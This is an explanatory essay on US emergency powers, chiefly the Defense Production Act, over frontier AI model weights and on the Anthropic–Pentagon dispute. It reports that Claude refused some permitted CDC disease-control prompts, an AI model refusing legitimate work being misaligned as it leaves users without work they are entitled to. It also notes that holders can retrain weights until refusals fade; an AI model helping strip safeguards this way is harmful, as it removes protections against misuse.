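# Emergency state powers over frontier model weights and what they mean for security

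## Model weights and what a government could demand of their owner

An artificial intelligence model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation that adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. In a 2024 report, RAND, a US research organisation, described weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and used "frontier" for models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. A small number of firms based in the United States and China make frontier models.

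Governments want frontier models for defence, intelligence and science, and they worry about who else has them. They ordinarily rely on contracts and regulation, but in a crisis a state may compel the owner to serve it, hand over a copy, share the model, change it or switch it off. The benefits to the state, and the damage it might do, depend a good deal on the nature of the weights file.

### The file and what it takes to run it

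Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, so outsiders can measure them. The chipmaker AMD (2026) counted about 2.78 trillion numbers, which take up 1.56 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder than storing it. The model uses only about 103 billion of the numbers for each fragment of text, but it may use different ones for the next fragment, so nearly all of them must be in the chips' fast memory at once. AMD spread them over a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), loading about 191 gibibytes of weights onto each. AMD also needed serving software, which loads the weights, accepts requests and returns answers.

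AMD used that equipment to start a working service and test it on 1,319 mathematics problems. It gave no figures for speed, and a whole ministry would need far more than one server. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a state would pay from tens to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic infrastructure to run open or licensed models for government and critical services. They estimate that staff who can test and operate such systems would cost tens of millions more each year.

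Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Customers send requests through an API, which lets one program call another. The computation happens on servers that hold the model, and only the answer is sent back, so millions of people can use a model without having a copy of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), notes that when Anthropic serves a model this way from its own machines, the weights never leave those machines.

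A new holder of the weights would also lack some of the techniques used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a firm can gather on guarded servers, with these techniques, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Banerjee, in a short and admittedly hasty blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks stolen weights reveal a model's architecture and not much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but neither source suggests that a government could learn from the weights how to build the next model.

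That matters because the weights become outdated. In a thought experiment in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, guesses that a copy obtained under pressure would fall behind other closed models within a quarter. The holder also can't simply install updates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

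### Why copying changes the problem

If an army takes a copy of a model's weights, the owner keeps the original and can still sell the service the same day, whereas the owner of a requisitioned ship no longer has the ship. The copy costs almost nothing to make, and whoever holds it can make more.

Laws written for scarce goods are a poor fit for model weights. In discussing the Defense Production Act, the main US statute for steering industry towards national defence, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that advanced chips are arguably scarce materials, but weights are software, which a holder can copy at will. The computing power that runs the model is scarce in the usual sense.

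The other difficulty is recalling weights once they have leaked. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. After such a leak, the owner can ask websites to take the file down but cannot find every private copy. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition and tried to keep from export in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through publications and free software, and the US government had removed most of the controls by 2000.

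An emergency order to hand over model weights could leave them exposed after the order ends. A state can return a commandeered ship when the war is over, but if it promises to delete its copy of the weights, even a promise it keeps may not end the exposure. The firm would have to trust that no other copy remained in a backup or with a contractor or thief.

### Access, custody and ownership

Arguments about government control of AI often fail to distinguish between access, custody and ownership. Access is the ability to use a model. Custody is physical and technical control over a copy of its weights. Ownership is the set of legal rights in the model. For closed weights, those rights depend heavily on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

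Ordinary commerce already divides custody, ownership and access among different parties. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers models made by other companies, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that each model sits in a dedicated account that its maker cannot enter. Amazon has custody of the model, the maker keeps ownership, and the customer gets access.

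The US military has gone further, by agreement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying a model on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic still owns the model but cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy or see what users type into it. The Pentagon complained in the dispute that a hostile supplier might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic cannot do this.

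A state that says it needs "control" of a model may need much less than ownership, and sometimes less than custody. Access in place, meaning use or inspection on the systems where the model is already held, creates no new copy to guard. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that governments will settle for control over strategic uses of AI without taking ownership. It compares this to telecommunications, where private firms built the networks and states later regulated them, then required access for national security.

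### The five demands

The mildest demand a government could make is to be served first. Something close to this happened in spring 2026 over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that the company was offering only to selected organisations. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected on grounds of computing power and security. Government use and new private customers would draw on the same machines. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The reports describe no legal order behind the objection.

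A state may instead want a copy of the weights on its own machines. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI had agreed to this, as its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* sets out. A compelled transfer would put the same weights on a similar system without OpenAI's agreement.

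The example of sharing with third parties has to be hypothetical. jhallard imagines a government that takes weights, or the right to train on a model's outputs, from a laboratory that resists it and gives them to a more willing rival. The government could do this faster than it could move a data centre, though the rival would not get the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

A government may demand that the owner change a model or its terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without certain restrictions on use. Anthropic had already built versions for national security customers by agreement, and *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes them as shaped by those customers' feedback. A government may also want a model restricted or stopped. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

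No single power covers all five. The US powers that roughly correspond to each are as follows, though how far each power reaches is debatable.

| Demand | Power a state would reach for | Who holds the weights afterwards | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve it first | Rated order: an order under the Defense Production Act that a firm must accept and fill ahead of other customers | The same holders as before | Other users lose capacity, perhaps including those defending hospitals or power grids |
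| Hand over a copy | Requisition: compulsory acquisition of property or its use, normally with a duty to pay | The firm and the state | Thieves have a second site to attack |
| Share with third parties | Compulsory licence: state permission to use protected intellectual property for payment, over the owner's objection | The firm and every recipient | Further copying passes out of anyone's control |
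| Change the model or its terms | Disputed; the Pentagon pointed to the Defense Production Act | The same holders as before, now with an altered model or looser terms | Safeguards disappear, or behaviour changes in ways nobody has tested |
| Restrict or stop it | Export control, for instance by an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named firm at once | The same holders as before | Legitimate users lose the service while copies elsewhere keep running |

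These powers are not interchangeable. Priority access lets a ministry be served first but does not give it custody of the weights. An export control can keep a model from foreign users without giving the government a copy. A compulsory licence permits the state to use the weights, but that permission is of little use while the file remains secret, so the state would also need to compel the owner to hand it over.

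### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers limit what people can do with a model in three ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how each works for Claude. Training makes the model tend to decline certain requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights. Filters are systems separate from the model that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Contract terms, which Anthropic calls its usage policy, are promises by the customer.

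Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has different safeguards from the commercial product. Its monitoring system records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

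An order that removes contract terms does not change the model's training. jhallard describes a scenario in which the government wins the contract it wants, then finds that the model still declines requests that look like automated killing or domestic surveillance. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, although no contract term prohibited disease control work. Anthropic and its partners had to adapt the service before the agency could work normally.

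When a firm hands over a model's weights, the limits trained into the model go with them, but the filters do not unless the firm supplies them too. Otherwise, the new holder has to build replacements or do without. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Kimi K3 to developers, tells them that implementing guardrails is their own responsibility. Banerjee, like Woodward and Rogoyski, points out that anyone with custody of the weights and some skill can also train the model further until its refusals fade. A government with its own copy might therefore not need the maker's help to remove this remaining safeguard, though it would need people who could do the work well.

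### What counts as an emergency

In law, an emergency is usually a condition that activates government powers, and the condition differs from one power to the next. Some powers can be used only after a formal declaration of emergency. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs such declarations by the president, which activate powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. Other powers require a war or the threat of one.

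Several of the powers that matter most for AI require only an official's finding. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule, according to Rozenshtein, who calls the June 2026 letter "standardless". Before the Pentagon can exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the step is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon's finding against Anthropic was arbitrary and the designation unlawful. The following month, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. When a power requires only a finding, its limits depend largely on how closely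 judges are willing to review that finding.

Three kinds of crisis could lead a government to use these powers. In a war, a defence ministry would want computing capacity ahead of commercial customers. It would probably also want copies of the model on its own networks, where neither an attack on a commercial data centre nor a dispute with the maker could cut off its access. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable a model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That fear had little basis for copies already on military systems, but it would be much more reasonable for a service that runs on the maker's own servers.

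A government would want to use a model with dangerous hacking ability and also to keep it from its enemies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that an early version of its strongest model had found serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers without human help. In April 2026, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described agencies asking to join the group that had access. A government can feasibly stop such a model only while few people hold the weights. In a joint British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Kimi K3 completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The closed models did clearly better, but an order to an American firm would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people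 have already downloaded.

The remaining case is a firm that refuses to supply its model, or will not do so on the state's terms. The urgency depends on what alternatives the state has. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes far longer. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for the removal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with a move to another vendor. A government with no substitute could make a serious case that it had to compel the firm. The Pentagon was not obviously in that position, since Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

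## Priority orders and allocations under the Defense Production Act

An American administration that wanted to compel an AI developer would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to organise industry for military production, and has renewed it more than 50 times. Three of its seven original titles remain. Title I concerns orders to firms, Title III authorises loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to increase production, and Title VII contains definitions, information-gathering powers and enforcement rules. Baker (2021), a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, concluded in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the act covers AI, although its drafters had steel and tanks in mind.

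The act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include disaster response, public health and the protection of infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for repeatedly stretching this definition to subsidise favoured industries. A government that wanted a frontier model for intelligence or cyber defence would have little trouble meeting it, but it is harder to say what the government could order the developer to do.

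### Three powers in one sentence

The core of Title I is section 101(a), which the U.S. Code reproduces in *Priority in contracts and orders*. It gives the president three powers. He may require a firm to perform defence contracts ahead of its other work (the priority power). To secure that priority, he may also require any firm capable of the work to accept such contracts. Finally, he may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

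The government routinely uses priority orders. The Defense Department alone applies priority ratings to about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker. Orders for foreign customers can also receive priority. In 2003, the government gave its highest priority rating to GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq.

The government's power to make firms accept contracts is less settled. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, President Trump authorised officials to use any power in the act to acquire N95 masks from 3M, which already made them. Baker finds the text unclear on whether a firm must accept new contracts. The phrase "performance under contracts" suggests that a contract already exists, but the president may also require "acceptance", which would add little if it covered only contracts the firm had already accepted. The broader reading therefore seems better for new orders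 of existing products, but it is much less secure for products a firm has never made. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its parent department appear to believe they can compel firms to accept those orders too. The pandemic did not settle the question, because General Motors and Ford made ventilators in partnership with companies that already knew how.

Allocation is the broadest power and the least familiar. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that the government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The government appears to have used it rarely since. Baker found only one apparent use, to designate airliners that the military can call on in a crisis, but in April 2020 FEMA used it to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without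 its approval, and Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of vaccines and test kits. These episodes did little to establish what a president may do with a power to allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he sees fit. Baker suspects that the wording is so broad that presidents hesitate to rely on it.

### Placing and answering a rated order

Presidents do not normally issue these orders themselves. A 2012 executive order divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. The health secretary handles health resources, for example, while AI would most likely fall to the Commerce Department, which covers industrial resources that no other department handles. Commerce runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700). The department has authorised the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the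 General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to place rated orders.

Each order must support a programme that the secretary of defence, energy or homeland security has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defence. Nobody has to declare an emergency. In section 101(d) Congress told agencies to write rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions".

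A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. It includes a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the customer is buying for national defence. Most rated orders carry the rating DO. DX is for the most urgent needs and must be approved by the secretary or deputy secretary of defence. A firm must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones.

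By default, the firm must accept a rated order. Under the rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, it may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders or impose different terms. The deadline to reply is normally set in working days, but it can be hours for an emergency preparedness order. If the firm cannot deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may not reject the requested date because of prior commitments to unrated customers.

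A firm may refuse an order altogether if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. These grounds matter a great deal for model weights, but Rozenshtein points out that they do not apply if Commerce directs otherwise.

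A firm must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for the resources it needs to fill the government's order (eCFR, *Extension of priority ratings*). A developer that rents its computing power would have to pass the rating on to the cloud company.

Wilful refusal to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier laboratory, but the threat of prison for its executives would matter more, as would an injunction, which federal district courts can issue to enforce the act. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has analysed the act's application to AI, thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might obtain within days.

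Section 707 shields a firm from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker reads this as covering breach of contract, so customers whose orders are delayed by a priority order could not sue the firm for that breach. Baker thinks the shield does not cover torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) because Congress did not mention them. If a developer rushed a model into service on government orders and it injured somebody, the developer might still have to pay damages.

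### What the scarcity finding limits

Section 101(b) contains the act's best-known restraint. A president who wants to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution and causing appreciable hardship. President Trump made this finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. For allocations by the Commerce Department, the regulations require the secretary to make the finding in writing and the president to approve it.

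This condition applies only to control over the general distribution of a "material", though people sometimes describe it as a condition on allocation in general. It does not apply to a rated order that puts one customer ahead of another, and it applies to an order to a single firm only if that order amounts to control over general distribution. Services and facilities are not covered because they are not materials.

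The drafting history supports that literal reading. A 1991 law added services to the allocation power in section 101(a) and to the separate energy power in section 101(c), including the clause that limits when a president may use the energy power. It left the word "material" unchanged in section 101(b). A court could decide that this was an oversight, but a government lawyer would have a good argument that the president may allocate AI services or data-centre capacity without finding that anything is scarce.

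The Commerce regulations limit allocation more tightly than the statute does. According to eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may use allocation only when priority orders would not secure enough supply for national defence, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the supply available for normal economic activity. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not require any of them to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. It may not ration at the retail level, which seems to rule out limiting how many questions each ChatGPT subscriber can ask. Before acting, it must prepare a plan that states what it will allocate, from whom, for how long, and how this will affect civilian customers.

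Officials can then issue three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires it to do something, such as move machines from one use to another, or to stop doing something. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use. A firm must comply with any of these orders as fully as it can. The allocation rules do not include the option to refuse an order because the firm does not supply the item, so a government with an unusual demand has a reason to prefer allocation orders.

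### Whether weights are a material or a service

The act defines "materials" and "services" broadly. Materials include products, components and items of supply, along with technical information that helps people use them. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". Critical technology items are materials that use or derive from a technology the president has designated as essential to national defence.

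A developer that runs a model and returns answers to customers is providing a service. Chips are materials, and a data centre is a facility. A file of weights is the hardest to classify, but "material" fits best because the file is a product that a firm can deliver. The president can prioritise or allocate a material that is not scarce, so weights can fall under the act even though they are easy to copy. That ease of copying does, however, make the section 101(b) finding of scarcity hard to support.

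Critical technology items are materials, so even if weights were classed as one, the government would still need the scarcity finding to control their general distribution. The label would help the government by bringing work on the model more clearly within "services". Rozenshtein notes that the government could use this wording to defend an order to retrain a model, though retraining and changed terms of use raise further legal problems.

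The scarcity finding therefore gives a developer little protection against the order it would most want to avoid, a demand for a copy of its weights. A government could make that demand of one developer without the finding, because it would not be controlling general distribution. It would need the finding to control who across the economy may have the weights, and would struggle to justify that on grounds of scarcity.

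### A rated order for 30 per cent of capacity

The act is best suited to a demand that the government be served first. Rozenshtein compares this to jumping the queue for a product that everyone else can buy, and notes that the government already uses the priority power for software and information technology services. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government might prioritise its access to cloud computing in a crisis.

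Suppose a developer can serve 100 units of demand and customers use 90 at the busiest time of day. During a war, the Pentagon wants 30 units for three months. A contracting officer would place a DO-rated order for the developer's ordinary service, specifying a start date and an amount of computation. If the government instead told the developer to hold back 30 per cent of its machines in case they were needed, rather than ordering a definite amount, that would be a set-aside, and Commerce would first have to write an allocation plan and explain why priority orders were not enough.

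The developer already sells the service, so it could not refuse the order by saying it doesn't supply it. It also could not refuse because it had promised the capacity to someone else. If it could provide only 20 units by the start date, it would have to say when it could provide 30.

To fill the order, the developer would use its 10 idle units and find 20 more. If it took all 20 from existing customers, they would have 70 units at the peak instead of 90, a cut of about 22 per cent. At night, when demand might be below 70, they would notice nothing. The developer could also take chips from training or research, which would spare its customers but slow its next model. Or it could rent more machines, but it would then have to pass the rating to the cloud company, whose unrated customers would wait instead.

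The effect on other users depends on who they are. A hospital using the model to find flaws in its software has no priority by default. The Department of Homeland Security could place a rated order on its behalf, since approved programmes include the protection of critical infrastructure. A DO order would rank equally with the Pentagon's DO order and would not displace it, whereas a DX order would take priority over both. The hospital would therefore depend on an official acting for it before the developer ran out of capacity.

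The Pentagon would pay the usual price and accept the usual terms. It would receive the model's outputs, and the weights would stay on the servers of the developer or its cloud provider. This use of Title I poses by far the least risk to the security of the weights.

### Ordering a copy of the weights

An order for the weights themselves could be very short, requiring the developer to deliver one file to a named government system by a certain date. Whether the developer had to accept it would depend on the exception for items it does not supply.

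Most closed developers sell access to a model's outputs and keep its weights. A developer that had never delivered its weights to anyone could reasonably reply to an order for them that it does not sell them, or that it keeps them only for its own use. That reply is not open to every developer. Anthropic has supplied Claude models for Pentagon systems, and OpenAI agreed to run o3 on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Such a firm might still argue that it supplies copies only of particular models and only under agreed security arrangements. That argument would be good for an unreleased model that has never left the developer's machines, but rather weak for an updated version of a model already on a classified network.

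Even if a developer had to deliver its weights, the rule on regular terms could help protect them. If the developer ordinarily supplies weights only to accredited facilities and limits who can access them, the government would normally have to accept those terms or let the developer reject the order, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

A government that expected a refusal might try allocation instead, because that route avoids the exception for items not supplied. But Commerce may allocate only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply without severe disruption. That condition would be hard to meet for model weights, because a developer can make as many copies of a file as anyone wants. Officials could answer that the shortage is of models they can run on isolated military networks, and that only a copy would relieve it. This argument has some force for a classified network that cannot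 reach a commercial service, but much less for a ministry that could use the model over an ordinary connection.

It is also unclear whether the power to "allocate" covers a demand for model weights, because the word usually means dividing a limited supply among users. Forcing an owner to make an extra copy and hand it to the state is closer to requisition, a power that Congress put in a different title of the same act and later allowed to lapse. That history suggests that Congress did not think the allocation power already included requisition. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also become suspicious of claims to large powers based on vague statutes. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress plainly authorised some compulsion here, but argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product.

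Under the current text, the government has a plausible claim to a copy of a model that its owner already delivers to customers, but a doubtful claim to one that the owner has kept in-house. No court has decided either case. Baker also expects challenges under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which protect speech, privacy from unreasonable searches, and property and fair procedure. He thinks a firm might argue that the allocation power has lapsed through disuse. He advises settling such questions before a crisis.

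### Sharing with third parties

The act lets the government direct a firm's output to a third party, as it did with GPS receivers for the British army. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could place a rated order for model access on behalf of an ally or a contractor. The developer would serve them as it serves any other customer, so they would not need a copy of the weights.

Title I gives the president no clear authority to force a developer to give its weights to a rival. The closest provision is the power to set "conditions" on an allocation, but the requirement to treat suppliers equitably would count against taking one developer's main asset and giving it to another. When Merck helped to manufacture Johnson & Johnson's coronavirus vaccine in 2021, the Biden administration used the act to give priority to Merck's supplies. It did not use the act to force Johnson & Johnson to share the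 vaccine, which Merck made under a licence.

Section 708, in Title VII, instead lets competitors make voluntary agreements to meet a national defence need, with the president's approval. Participants gain protection from antitrust law. FEMA sponsored one such agreement in August 2020 so that companies could coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. In a crisis, developers might use a similar agreement to share computing power or findings about a dangerous model. Baker considers the section so convoluted that it seems designed to deter people from using it. A developer that did not want to share could also decline to join.

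### Information gathering under Title VII

The US government has already applied the act to AI through section 705, a less forceful power that lets the president require information from firms, by subpoena if necessary. The Commerce Department uses it to survey industries about their suppliers, research, finances and security. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

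President Biden relied on this power in an executive order of October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers also had to report who held the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein observes that the episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not apply to AI, but says that moving from requiring reports to issuing Title I orders would be an "enormous escalation".

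Reporting does not change who holds the weights, but it carries some risk, because a government database describing how every major laboratory guards its weights would be useful to a thief. The act keeps submissions confidential on request, unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. In practice, Commerce treats all survey answers as confidential. Baker recommended in 2021 that Congress or the president also set cybersecurity standards for information collected this way.

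It is unclear whether officials could subpoena the weights themselves under section 705. The power extends to records and facilities, and a weights file is arguably a record. But the government may use the power only as far as it needs to administer or enforce the act, and a demand for information is a weak basis for running a developer's model. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own systems would be easier to justify.

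### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Section 2004 of a temporary spending law, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, extended the previous deadline of 30 September. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

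That explains how President Trump could invoke the act on 22 October, three weeks after the old deadline. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that the administration planned to spend $150 million to increase petrol and diesel production. This was an offer of money to industry, so it doesn't show how the government would enforce a rated order against an AI developer.

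As of 5 December 2026, the government can still place rated orders for AI services, but its general power to do so will lapse in less than a week unless Congress passes another short extension or a longer rewrite such as H.R. 7688. If Congress does neither, the energy power in section 101(c) will survive, because Congress protected it separately in 1975. That power might help get electricity or equipment to power stations, but it would not give the government priority access to a model.

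The armed forces could fall back on one other statute, the Selective Service Act, which the procurement rules in *Priorities and Allocations* cite as a further basis for the same ordering system. Its powers do not depend on the December deadline, but they cover articles and materials for military use. A developer could argue that answers from a model running on the developer's own servers are neither articles nor materials.

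## Whether the government can force a company to change its model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without some of its limits. It never carried out the threat. Instead, it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and the court rulings that followed concern that exclusion. No court has decided whether the act lets the government remove limits from a developer's contracts or make the developer train them out of its model.

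### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

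On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Rozenshtein gives the deadline as 180 days. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior defence official said the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The court's account describes a change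 of contract terms, while the official's could mean a change to the model itself.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in that period. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

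None of these steps invoked the Defense Production Act. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, by three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), also says that the Pentagon threatened to use the act but used the designation instead.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

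The district court in San Francisco suspended the government's actions against Anthropic on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April because it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The surviving designation kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

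On 27 August, the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. It held that the section 3252 designation was unlawful, that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The main evidence came from the government's own documents. A four-page Pentagon memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also stopped defending the memorandum's main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems.

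The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority counted this as manipulation that could deny the product's function. It considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic objected that it cannot access a copy it has already delivered. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them.

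The rulings conflict less on the statutes than they appear to, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. They disagree mainly about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks broke down. The San Francisco court considered much the same sequence, but noted that the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Both readings fit the dates, but the memorandum's complaints about the press make the San Francisco court's somewhat more convincing, at least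 as an explanation of why the government went so far beyond ending a contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deceptive, subversive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

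The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier partly because of limits the supplier has trained into its model, but it does not allow the government to order a change to a model. Other leading developers also train limits into their models. A company that depended on defence work might remove some of its limits without an order.

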